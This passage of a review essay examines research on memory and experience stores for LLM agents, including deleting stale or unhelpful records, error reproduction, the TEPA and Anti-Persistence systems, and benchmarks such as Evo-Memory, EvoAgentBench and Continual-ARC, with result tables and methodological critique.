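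The strict filter stands in for a human reviewer who always knows the right answer. Few real agents have such a reviewer, and SkillClaw's nightly validation showed that quality is hard to judge from one or two runs. The last row of the table is therefore closer to an upper limit than to what a company should expect.

### Correct records that don't help

An agent can also make a mistake by copying a correct record. Suppose a record contains code that counts how many patients received a drug during their first hospital stay, and a new question asks about their last. A search would probably match the question to that record, but an agent that copied the code would count patients from the wrong stay.

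Xiong and colleagues tested whether deleting records would help with this. One rule removed records that the agent had rarely retrieved lately. A second removed records that the agent had used at least five times or so with poor results. These are the scores with the strict filter, which had already kept out wrong answers:

| Records deleted | Patient records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
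| None | 38.9% (1,012) | 50.9% (1,178) | 63.3% (860) |
| Rarely retrieved | 39.0% (302) | 50.9% (467) | 61.8% (148) |
| Poor results | 42.7% (784) | 51.8% (846) | 67.7% (755) |
| Both rules combined | 42.9% (248) | 49.8% (323) | 63.5% (82) |

Deleting records with poor results raised success on all three tasks, by up to about 4 points. Most of those records must have been correct when they were added to the store, so checking records only when they are added isn't enough.

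The deleted records may have been useless more often than misleading. The agent's outputs resembled them less than they resembled the records it kept, even though the new tasks were just as similar to the tasks in the deleted records. This suggests that the agent couldn't use the deleted records and relied on its own reasoning instead. If it had been copying them blindly, its outputs should have looked more like them.

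Most of each store was also unnecessary. On the network task, the agent did better with 82 well-chosen records than with 1,300 unfiltered ones. When Xiong and colleagues capped the patient-records store at 100 entries, the agent still did well compared with one whose 100 starting examples never changed. The number of entries is therefore a poor measure of how much an agent has learned.

Deletion also needs a reliable judge. When a model judged the results, deleting poorly performing entries lowered success on the network task from 60.7% to 53.1%. Xiong and colleagues report that filtering and deletion together gained an average of 10 points over a store that keeps everything. Judging by their tables, the gain was 16.9 points when both steps used known answers and 4.5 points when both relied on a model. The 4.5-point gain is more relevant to an agent working without an answer key.

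### Passing on only the latest experience

*Iterative Experience Refinement of Software-Developing Agents* (Dang, Qian and colleagues, 2024) had already found that a small part of a store can work as well as the whole. In the experiment, agents running GPT-3.5 wrote programs from 1,200 short descriptions, in six batches. Each batch of agents could read only the experience from the previous batch in one version, and from all earlier batches in the other.

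Agents that read only the latest batch had an average quality score of 0.637, and agents that read all batches scored 0.634. Agents with a store that never changed after its first filling scored 0.578, and agents with no stored experience scored 0.467. Reading only the latest batch gave less stable results, because one bad batch could spoil everything the next one had to read.

The quality score combines whether a program has unfinished parts, whether it runs, and how similar the code's embedding is to the description's. It doesn't test whether the program works as described, so an agent could copy a mistake in a program's logic many times without lowering the score.

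Dang and colleagues then pruned the larger store from 8,053 entries to 930, or 11.5% of its original size. They kept the entries that recorded a large improvement to a program and those that agents retrieved most. Quality stayed about the same or improved.

They also report that agents retrieved a shrinking share of the unpruned store, which they interpret as a sign of falling quality. But the share would shrink anyway, because every batch had about the same number of tasks while the store kept growing. The pruning result is better evidence that most entries weren't needed.

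It is less clear why the latest batch was enough. A single batch may have covered most of what there was to learn, or older lessons may have survived indirectly because the agents that produced the latest entries had read the earlier ones. Mistakes could survive in the same indirect way.

### Why deleting a bad lesson may not end it

Wang and colleagues call this "error reproduction". Suppose an agent looking for a mug opens every cabinet before it finds one, and a model infers the rule "always open every cabinet first". The next agent follows the rule, wastes ten steps and still completes the task. Even if someone then deletes the rule, a model may infer it again from the record of the second attempt. A filter that keeps only successes would keep both records, because both attempts succeeded.

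Wang and colleagues break the process into three probabilities. The first, *q*, is the chance that the records behind a new lesson include one from an agent that had read a faulty lesson. If they do, *α* is the chance that the new lesson is faulty too, and *η* is the chance that such a faulty lesson enters the store. The chance that all three happen is *qαη*. With invented values of 50%, 40% and 50%, all three would happen for one new lesson in ten.

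Deleting the parent doesn't remove the records it influenced, so *q* can stay high. Setting those records aside would lower *q*, and checking new lessons would lower *η*. But the formula doesn't show that faulty parents cause faulty lessons, since a model might produce just as many faulty lessons from clean records.

The evidence that stored mistakes are reproduced in practice is only correlational. Wang and colleagues flagged a stored lesson as faulty if agents that retrieved it did at least 5 points worse on held-out tasks than agents that didn't. In most of the six settings they examined, lessons with a flagged parent were more likely to be flagged themselves, by up to 55 percentage points.

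Task difficulty could explain this without any inheritance. Agents retrieve lessons about hard tasks when they face hard tasks, so both old and new lessons from those tasks will look harmful. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but they don't report how many lessons were in each group and didn't check the totals against the detailed logs. Researchers could test for inheritance directly by planting a faulty rule in some stores, deleting it after a few rounds, and checking whether it then appeared more often in those stores than in stores that never had it.

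### Writing lessons for one task and discarding them

The proposed remedy, Anti-Persistence, keeps records of attempts but never stores a lesson. When a new task arrives, the agent either reads similar records directly or has a model turn them into guidance, which can be a pattern of actions to imitate, a plan, or a list of mistakes to avoid. The system discards the guidance after the task.

To choose among the four options, the system looks at how each one did on similar past tasks. It ranks them by

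average reward + 0.5 × √(ln *N* / *n*)

where *N* is the number of similar tasks it found and *n* is how many of them used that option. With ten similar tasks, an option used twice gets a bonus of 0.54 and one used four times gets 0.38. The bonus makes the system try options it knows little about. The reward includes a small penalty for writing guidance, because that takes an extra call to the model.

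Wang and colleagues' comparison of stored lessons and trajectories, described earlier, also included this system and three existing methods. It used ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld with Llama-4-Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma-4-31B. In each round, an agent attempted 50 training tasks and updated its memory, then took the held-out test with the memory frozen. The averages cover all nine combinations of model and benchmark after the last round:

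| What the agent kept | Average success | Combinations below no memory |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ReAct) | 40.6% | |
| ExpeL's records and insights | 45.0% | 3 |
| Skills, with regular pruning (AutoRefine) | 46.7% | 1 |
| Lessons | 49.0% | 0 |
| Lessons and trajectories | 49.3% | 1 |
| Reflections on attempts (Reflexion) | 52.9% | 0 |
| Trajectories | 53.5% | 0 |
| Trajectories, with guidance written on demand | 59.9% | 0 |

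The title *More Memory, Worse Agents* overstates these results, since agents with stored lessons outperformed agents without memory in all nine combinations. It better fits the comparison between trajectories alone and trajectories plus lessons, where adding the lessons lowered performance by about four points.

Memory noticeably hurt performance in a few cases. With Llama, ExpeL scored 7.2% on ALFWorld and 5.0% on ScienceWorld, compared with 29.3% and 9.4% for the agent without memory. With Gemma, ExpeL lost 4.7 points on WebShop. When Llama had both lessons and trajectories, its ScienceWorld score declined in the later rounds to 7.2%. It may have been giving up early, since it made only about one model call per task, compared with five when it read trajectories alone. AutoRefine's only loss was less than a point.

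Reflexion, an older method that stores an agent's written reflections on its attempts, did almost as well as trajectories. Stored text written by a model is therefore not always worse than raw records.

On-demand guidance may also have a smaller lead over plain trajectories than it appears to. Wang and colleagues tried eight other settings of the system with Qwen, changing how fast old results lose weight or how many records it retrieves. On ALFWorld these scored 86% to 92%, compared with 96.0% for the chosen setting and 84.4% for trajectories alone. On WebShop they scored 45% to 50%, compared with 54.0% and 50.7%. Only the chosen setting beat plain trajectories on WebShop, and its lead there may have been partly luck.

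### What changes when the guidance stays

A more direct test kept the system the same and changed only whether it discarded its guidance or stored it for later tasks:

| Model and benchmark | No memory | Guidance stored | Guidance discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, ALFWorld | 29.3% | 26.7% | 54.7% |
| Llama, WebShop | 33.3% | 34.0% | 46.3% |
| Qwen, ALFWorld | 70.4% | 92.7% | 96.0% |
| Qwen, WebShop | 36.0% | 47.3% | 54.0% |

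Discarding the guidance helped in all four cases. With Llama, storing it removed essentially all the benefit of memory, while Qwen kept well over half. Guidance written for one task may not suit the next, and a more capable model may be better at ignoring it.

Old guidance could have caused these results without any mistakes being copied, either because agents misapplied it directly or because it crowded more useful records out of the prompt. Another experiment supports this simpler explanation. Wang and colleagues added a set of WebShop skills to the on-demand system as a fixed extra layer. Success fell from 56% to 44%, even though GPT-5.5 had vetted the skills and nothing new could enter that layer.

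For an agent that relied only on stored lessons, the same vetting raised the success rate from 38.7% to 46.0%. Vetted lessons may therefore be worth using instead of unvetted ones, but not when the agent could work from the original records.

Wang and colleagues also measured the immediate effect of incorrect rules. GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of skills for the same purpose, one with a correct rule and one with an incorrect rule. Qwen solved 40% of 30 AppWorld tasks with the correct versions, 23% with no skills and 20% with the incorrect versions. It solved about one task fewer with the incorrect versions than with no skills. The test is too small to rule out larger harm, but it suggests that a capable model doesn't follow every bad rule it reads.

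### Pruning skills that nobody uses

Deletion can help even if it doesn't target mistakes. In *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied agents that recorded skills while making 50 or 100 attempts at a single machine-learning competition or GPU programming problem. Each task began with an empty skill library, so the study concerns learning within a task.

An unmanaged library of skills improved performance by only 2.1% on average over having none. Removing any skill that the agent had ignored for five attempts in a row added another 4.1%. The gain from deletion was small, but it appeared in all six combinations of model and benchmark, which would happen only about 1.6% of the time if deletion made no difference. With gpt-oss-120b on the competitions, deletion left the agent with 31 skills instead of 312.

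This rule would keep a wrong skill if the agent chose it often. The rule probably helped by making good skills easier to find. The weakest model, gpt-oss-120b, read six or seven skills from the library per attempt, while the strongest, GPT-6 Sol, read about one every two attempts. A better model may therefore gain less from a skill library and be harmed less by a bad one.

Merging similar skills helped less, with a gain of 2.2%. In one run, a skill recorded that a particular expression needed another closing parenthesis. After three merges, only general advice about balancing brackets remained. The same error came back at attempt 79. At attempt 80, the agent read the merged skill but didn't change the faulty line, and it failed again.

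Turning proven skills into permanent rules gave a 3.0% gain but created another problem. In one competition, the agent adopted a rule for improving LightGBM, a decision-tree model. It later switched to a neural network, which produced every subsequent best result. The LightGBM rule was still correct and stayed in the prompt, but it no longer applied to what the agent was doing.

### When the facts change

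Other entries become false, for example when a company replaces a tool or a user changes their mind. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by changing which tool worked partway through a series of 160 tasks. While the old tool did not work, the success rate was 21.0% with a store that kept every entry and 30.9% with no memory. In a version that ran real programs on real files, the rates were 20.3% and 29.8%.

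These tests used no language model. A fixed program chose the tool, so the results show how outdated entries affect a system that follows its memory mechanically. Language models don't always follow their memory. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the agent's prompt contained the correct, latest value in 55 test episodes, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them. Agents may therefore ignore some outdated entries as well.

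Zhou and colleagues describe when outdated entries make memory worse than no memory. Suppose an outdated entry turns up in 50% of tasks and the agent follows it 60% of the time. That lowers the success rate by 30 percentage points, so memory helps only if the entries that are still correct raise it by more than 30. Better search doesn't necessarily help, because an outdated entry about a tool is still relevant to a question about that tool.

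Filtering for success doesn't solve this problem either, because the old entries were correct when the agent stored them. Zhou and colleagues also tried replacing an old entry whenever the agent had a new success on the same subject, but the score was the same 21.0%. The agent kept failing as long as it followed the old entry, so it rarely had a new success to store.

Their system, TEPA, also learns from failures. It groups entries by subject and counts how often later results support or contradict each one. It archives an entry when

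(supporting results + 1) / (all results + 2)

falls below 0.3, or when the entry's recent success rate falls below 0.34. The second rule matters most for entries with a good record. After ten successes, the first rule would need 25 failures to remove an entry, whereas the second needs only a few. TEPA reached 95.0% while the old tool was out of use, and most of its errors came just after the change.

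The advantage was smaller in a test with a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which answered questions about facts that had changed. It got 58.3% right with a store that kept everything and 89.0% with TEPA. Replacing each old fact with the newest one also gave 89.0%, because the agent was given the new facts and didn't have to discover them. Removing entries can also make results much worse. On a much longer history, TEPA answered none of the questions, while the store that kept everything answered 35%.

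TEPA has to identify when two entries are about the same thing. In the first test, each entry had a label that made this easy. When Zhou and colleagues corrupted 20% of the labels, the success rate after the change fell from 95.0% to 77.7%.

*StaleBench* (2026) found a similar weakness in a store that a language model edits. An agent reading the edited store answered 98.0% of questions correctly when new facts used the same full names as the old ones, but 81.3% when they used short forms of the names. The search often failed to find the old entry, so the model could not correct it. Agents that share a store may well use different names for the same customer, file or tool, and one agent's correction could then leave another's outdated entry in place.

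## Benchmarks that separate learning from repetition

A store can keep copied mistakes and outdated facts for a long time if nobody tests it on new tasks. Repetition can also look like learning, as it may have when XferAgent made three passes over the same questions. Several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 are designed to separate the two, and their results show how much a growth curve depends on how researchers plot it.

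A running average can keep rising after learning has stopped, as Agent Workflow Memory's may have done, and it can even hide a decline. Suppose an agent works through 400 tasks:

| Tasks | Success on these tasks | Running average |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 20% | 20.0% |
| 101–200 | 60% | 40.0% |
| 201–300 | 50% | 43.3% |
| 301–400 | 45% | 43.8% |

The agent stopped learning after task 200 and then got worse. The running average kept rising because the agent's later, poorer results were still better than its average so far. Testing frozen copies of the store on held-out tasks avoids this problem.

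### Evo-Memory and the choice of baseline

Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues (2025), in *Evo-Memory*, turned ten existing datasets into streams of tasks. After each task, the agent learned whether it had succeeded and updated its memory. They compared more than ten memory methods, including two of their own. ExpRAG retrieves similar past tasks with their outcomes. ReMem also lets the agent reason, or prune and reorganise its memory, during a task.

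On four sets of game-like tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 24% of the time with the plain baseline. Five existing memory methods, including Mem0 and Agent Workflow Memory, scored 49% or 50%, about twice as high. ReAct, a baseline agent that reasons before it acts and keeps nothing between tasks, scored 57%, higher than all five memory methods.

ReMem scored 78%. Like ReAct, it reasons between actions, so its 21-point lead over ReAct is a better estimate of what memory contributed than its 54-point lead over the plain baseline. On exam questions and tool use, however, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged only 37% with ReAct and 59% with the plain baseline, so the fairest comparison is with whichever agent without memory does best on the task.

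These are the success rates on that basis:

| Model and tasks | Better agent without memory | ExpRAG | ReMem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, ALFWorld (household chores) | 51% | 74% | 92% |
| Claude, BabyAI (following instructions in a grid world) | 57% | 62% | 73% |
| Claude, PDDL (planning puzzles) | 75% | 72% | 83% |
| Claude, ScienceWorld (simple experiments) | 44% | 46% | 62% |
| Gemini, ALFWorld | 24% | 59% | 66% |
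| Gemini, BabyAI | 61% | 56% | 53% |
| Gemini, PDDL | 22% | 17% | 22% |
| Gemini, ScienceWorld | 34% | 53% | 58% |

ReMem improved scores in six of the eight cases, most of all on ALFWorld. The gains were smaller on exam questions and tool use, where it raised the average by 4 points with Claude and 6 with Gemini. Most of the consistent improvement there came from choosing and calling software tools.

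### Similar tasks and the order they arrive in

The coverage model predicts a large gain on ALFWorld, where the chores are very similar. Wei and colleagues tested this idea across datasets by measuring how close each task's embedding was to the centre of its dataset. ReMem helped more on datasets with more similar tasks, with a correlation of 0.72 for Gemini and 0.56 for Claude.

With only ten or so datasets, the lower correlation could be due to chance. The datasets with similar tasks also differ from the varied ones in other ways. ALFWorld and the planning puzzles are long, interactive tasks, while the varied datasets are mostly hard exam questions, where a past solution may not help much even when the questions are similar. A cleaner test would vary the similarity of tasks within one dataset.

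Wei and colleagues varied the order of tasks within a dataset. With Claude on the same ALFWorld and ScienceWorld tasks, ExpRAG averaged 57% when easy tasks came first and 69% when hard tasks came first. ReMem scored 77% and 81%, respectively. The 12-point difference for ExpRAG is twice its lead over ReAct in the main comparison, so researchers who test only one order can easily mistake a lucky sequence for a good memory.

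Task order can also change the shape of a curve, since later tasks may be easier or harder. A control agent without memory should therefore face the same sequence, and learning should be judged by the gap between the two agents. Wei and colleagues plotted ReMem against a simpler baseline in this way, and they warn that the individual curves mean little alone.

Storing failed attempts could also hurt performance, as it did in StreamBench. When Wei and colleagues kept failed attempts along with successful ones, ExpRAG's success rate on ALFWorld with Gemini fell from 59% to 25%. They describe ReMem as robust to failures, and it was with Claude, but with Gemini its average on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld fell from 62% to 54%.

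### Online gains that disappear on new tasks

Evo-Memory scores agents only on the tasks in the stream. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is One Score Enough?*, added tests that show what an agent can do outside it. Their framework, SeqMem-Eval, has four main measures of performance:

- The online score is the share of tasks an agent solves as they arrive.
- Held-out generalisation is its success on a fixed set of new tasks, tested with the memory as it stood at different points in the stream.
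- Backward transfer is the change in its success on an earlier task after later updates to the memory.
- Forgetting is the drop from its best result on an earlier task to its latest one.

The experiments tested eight versions of existing memory methods with Qwen3-8B, a small model. Memory raised the online score in 39 of the 44 combinations of method and dataset, but it raised the final held-out score in only 18 and lowered it in 20.

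An agent can do much better on the tasks it learns from without gaining anything it can use elsewhere. On APIBench, a test of choosing the right software function, G-Memory, which organises past attempts into a graph, raised the online score from 64.5% to 80.8%. But its final score on held-out tasks was 67.5%, compared with 67.8% without memory, and its held-out scores tended to fall over the stream of tasks.

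The largest online gains came from a version of ExpeL that could retry tasks. Dong and colleagues also ran ExpeL with a single try, which gives an idea of how much the retries mattered. These are the changes in percentage points compared with no memory:

| Tasks | Online, with retries | Held-out, with retries | Online, single try | Held-out, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (Python) | +9.1 | 0.0 | +4.6 | +3.1 |
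| MATH-500 | +11.6 | 0.0 | +4.8 | +2.5 |
| APIBench | +17.5 | +5.5 | +6.1 | −1.1 |
| Engineering questions | +16.9 | +4.2 | +3.3 | +8.3 |
| Physics questions | +14.1 | +3.1 | +2.2 | −3.1 |
| ALFWorld | +26.4 | −12.5 | +6.4 | −16.7 |
| Average | +15.9 | about 0 | +4.6 | −1.2 |

Removing retries cut the average online gain by 71%. The drop was almost the same for MiniMax-M2.7, a larger model, whose average online gain fell from 14.8 points to 4.8. Most of ExpeL's apparent learning therefore came from retrying tasks. A compute-matched comparison, like SAGE's, would give the agent without memory the same number of tries.

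The 44 cases taken together are much better evidence than the ALFWorld result, which looks the most dramatic, with a gain of 26.4 points online and a loss of 12.5 points on held-out chores. All the held-out scores are multiples of 1/24, so the test probably had only 24 chores, and the loss would be a difference of three. The held-out chores were also easier, since the agent without memory solved 75% of them but only 53% of those in the stream.

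ALFWorld also shows that a rising held-out curve is evidence of successful learning only when compared with a no-memory baseline. With retries, ExpeL's held-out success rose by about 22 points over the stream, according to a fitted line, but still ended below that baseline. The memories stored early on seem to have done harm that later experience only partly repaired.

### When forgetting is partly noise

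Dong and colleagues interpret falls in the running average as a sign that memory degrades. But on APIBench, the running average was lowest halfway through the stream in 12 of the 16 runs with memory, across two models and several very different methods. The agents in those 12 runs probably didn't all lose useful memories at the same point. A cluster of hard tasks in the first half would explain the shared low better.

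Their other measures are more informative. One is whether an agent does better on a task immediately after storing its experience of that task, including feedback. The improvement was often below 5 percentage points and sometimes negative. This is a much easier test than applying a lesson to a new task, so many of the updates can't have recorded anything very useful. Later updates often helped with recent tasks, but the benefit didn't reliably grow as experience accumulated.

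Forgetting generally increased with the number of updates since a task. Some of that increase would appear even if agents forgot nothing, because the measure compares the latest result with the best so far. Suppose an agent always has a 60% chance of solving a task. After two tests, there is an 84% chance that it has solved the task at least once, so its measured forgetting averages 24 points. After four tests, the average is 37 points. Real models answer the same question more consistently than this, so the effect should be smaller. Testing an agent without memory the same number of times would show the size of this effect.

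Memory also increases token use. ExpRAG used more than four times as many tokens as the agent without memory, ExpeL with retries used 7.4 times as many, and one version of Dynamic Cheatsheet used 36 times as many to get results close to those of methods that used far fewer. An agent without memory could have used those extra tokens for more attempts or longer reasoning.

### Useful lessons that automatic methods miss

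An agent may fail to improve on held-out tasks because its earlier tasks contained nothing relevant. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) designed *EvoAgentBench* to rule this out. They collected agents' attempts at web research, programming problems, software repair and office work, with the agents running on three models. From these attempts, a language model extracted reusable procedures, each with a condition for when to use it and a limit on where it applies. Other model calls and human experts merged only procedures that worked in the same way.

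Gao and colleagues then chose 528 training tasks and 267 test tasks. No test task appears in training, but each shares at least one procedure with a training task. An agent therefore can't succeed by repeating a stored answer, and there is always something relevant to learn from the training tasks.

They compared three automatic methods with a set of curated skills, using two agent programs, three models and four types of task, or 24 combinations in all. The automatic methods learned from the agent's own training attempts. The table shows the average change from no stored experience, in percentage points:

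| Method | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.5-397B | Gemma-4-31B | Combinations with a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memento (retrieves past cases) | −2.4 | +1.5 | −0.7 | 7 of 24 |
| ReasoningBank (retrieves general strategies) | +3.6 | +2.4 | +0.4 | 6 of 24 |
| GEPA (improves one prompt for all tasks) | +1.2 | +3.5 | +5.7 | 4 of 24 |
| Curated skills | +7.5 | +10.5 | +5.8 | 0 of 24 |

The curated skills came from attempts by Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek models, and they helped Qwen and Gemma models in every combination. Lessons therefore carried over between models, as with FLEX's libraries, although people had helped organise the curated skills.

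Every automatic method had some losses, but most were small enough to be noise. The exception was Memento on software repair with one agent program and the smaller Qwen model, where success fell from 45.8% to 9.5%. Even a method that truly adds 3 points everywhere will show losses in about 27% of its results, or six or seven out of 24, if each measurement has a standard error of 5 points. The difference in average gains is stronger evidence than the presence of losses. Over the three models, the curated skills added an average of 7.9 points, compared with 3.5 for GEPA, 2.1 for ReasoningBank and a loss of 0.5 for Memento.

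Gao and colleagues argue that the bottleneck is how methods extract lessons from attempts and match them to new tasks. The curated skills came only from training tasks, so those tasks contained the necessary information. The agents could also use it, since they improved when given the right skill.

Two advantages of the curated skills, though, make it hard to tell how much each of those steps matters. They were written with access to three models' attempts and the correct answers, while each automatic method had only its own agent's attempts and results. The benchmark's labels also determined which skills each test task received, and those labels came partly from earlier attempts at the same task. A real agent would have to work out which skill applies.

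Two more conditions would help show whether the problem is matching or extraction. In one, agents would find the curated skills by ordinary search. If most of the gain disappeared, matching would be the main problem. In the other, the labels would select among automatically written lessons, and poor results would suggest that extraction was the problem. Precise matching may not always be necessary, since GEPA almost equalled the curated skills with Gemma while using the same prompt for every task.

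### Skills written without experience

Jiang and colleagues cited a 1.3-point average loss from self-written skills, a figure from an earlier version of *SkillsBench*. In the latest version (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), self-written skills lowered success by 8.1 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 11.3 for GPT-5.5 and 11.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, each running in its developer's own agent program. Human-curated skills raised success by 18 to 25 points for the same three agents, and by 16.6 points on average across 18 combinations of model and program.

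The larger losses don't show that newer models write worse skills, because the earlier average covered seven combinations of agent and model and the new tests cover only three. The tasks have also changed. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026), a study that uses the revised benchmark, compares its 87 tasks with an earlier set of 86 and finds only 79 in common, some with new instructions, skills or software environments.

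More importantly for experience stores, the agent still writes its skills before it attempts the task, from general knowledge alone. Li and colleagues examined the attempts and found three reasons for the losses. Some agents never found the skills they had written, writing skills took effort away from the task, and some agents confidently wrote skills that were wrong. An agent reading a store that others had already filled wouldn't lose effort to writing.

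The results for curated skills also fit the idea that stores help most with knowledge a model lacks. The average gain was 28.8 points on natural science tasks, which often need specialised procedures, and 11.6 on software engineering, which models already know well. Skills with at most three modules did better than larger bundles.

### Puzzles that return with new inputs

*Continual-ARC* (2026) describes a test of learning from experience that penalizes every hint. Agents solve grid puzzles in separate conversations, and each puzzle returns later with a new input, so agents can reuse the rule but not the earlier answer. They know from the instructions that puzzles recur, which gives them a reason to save what they learn. Held-out puzzles test whether agents also get better at unfamiliar ones, and the control repeats the same tests with memory wiped.

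An agent can ask for another worked example or submit an answer and find out if it is wrong. According to *Told what to keep, they keep it* (2026), a blog post about the benchmark, each example or wrong answer adds one unit to the agent's cost, and an unsolved puzzle counts as the full budget of 16. An agent that remembers the rule could therefore solve a returning puzzle at almost no cost. Cost can also keep falling after the success rate has reached 100%.

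Three agent programs running GPT-6 Luna saved almost nothing with their normal memory settings. One, hermes-agent, read its skill files on nearly all of the 175 returns at each of three effort levels, but the files contained only general advice. Another never created its long-term store in 600 sessions.

On 46 returns, hermes-agent received notes that named the puzzle. It solved 52% of these and used 73% of the budget, compared with 81% and 38% on the other 129. Misleading notes could explain the difference, but so could difficulty, because an agent may write more notes about puzzles it finds hard. Memory had a clearer effect on behaviour. At low effort, hermes-agent ran code 2.7 times per puzzle with memory and 15.4 times without it, so reading its notes seems to have replaced some of the work of solving the puzzle.

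Agents did much better when they had to keep one runnable program for each puzzle, saving between 17% and 62% of the cost that learning could have removed. An agent can check such a program immediately by running it, as with Voyager's skills.

Storing the right rule does not guarantee that an agent sees it. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) describes an agent program that stored a rule for every recurring puzzle but loaded only six entries, which it selected before it saw the task. The right rule reached the agent in 40 of the 154 cases where a puzzle returned and a rule for it was available. For such an agent, success would probably level off early as the store grew, however good the rules were, because each new rule competes for the same six places.

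### Whether stronger models manage memory better

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) suggests that newer models are better at deciding what to keep. In one test, models answered a series of database questions and could learn from their mistakes. According to *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only unchecked guesses. Opus 5 was the first model to test its rules before saving them, and it also saved past answers and warnings about traps. The later Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 gained substantially from memory.

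Anthropic also had models play the game *Pokémon Red*, where players earn badges as they progress. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote 413 memory files in 10,000 steps, many of which soon went out of date, and earned one badge. Claude Fable 5 kept nine files containing plans and tested rules, and earned four badges. Opus 5.5 finished the game. But newer models are also better at games, so these results don't show how much the better notes helped. Having the models swap notes would be a fairer test.

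Instructions also matter, and the best ones seem to depend on the model. Lorica reports that more explicit instructions raised an older model's score from 0.364 to 0.641 in one of Anthropic's experiments, while stronger models often did better with broad goals. Forcing a model to record only its failures reduced the benefit of memory. But recent models can need explicit instructions too. In Continual-ARC, GPT-6 Luna saved almost nothing until it was told exactly what to keep. A capable model may be able to write useful entries but not do so by default.

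EvoAgentBench tested Qwen models with 27 billion and 397 billion parameters. Curated skills produced a gain of 7.5 points with the smaller model and 10.5 with the larger, while the best automatic method produced gains of 3.6 and 3.5. The larger model made better use of good lessons, but the automatic methods didn't supply it with better ones. Both are well behind the current best models, which might extract more from the same attempts.

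A better model doesn't remove the problems of many agents writing at once, either. In another experiment Lorica describes, several agents analysed contracts and updated a shared table at the same time. They overwrote each other's work, and the final table had only 41 of the 57 required facts. A store with a separate page for each contract and word-for-word quotations of the terms captured all 57. Separate pages would prevent the overwriting, but some of the improvement may have come from the exact quotations.
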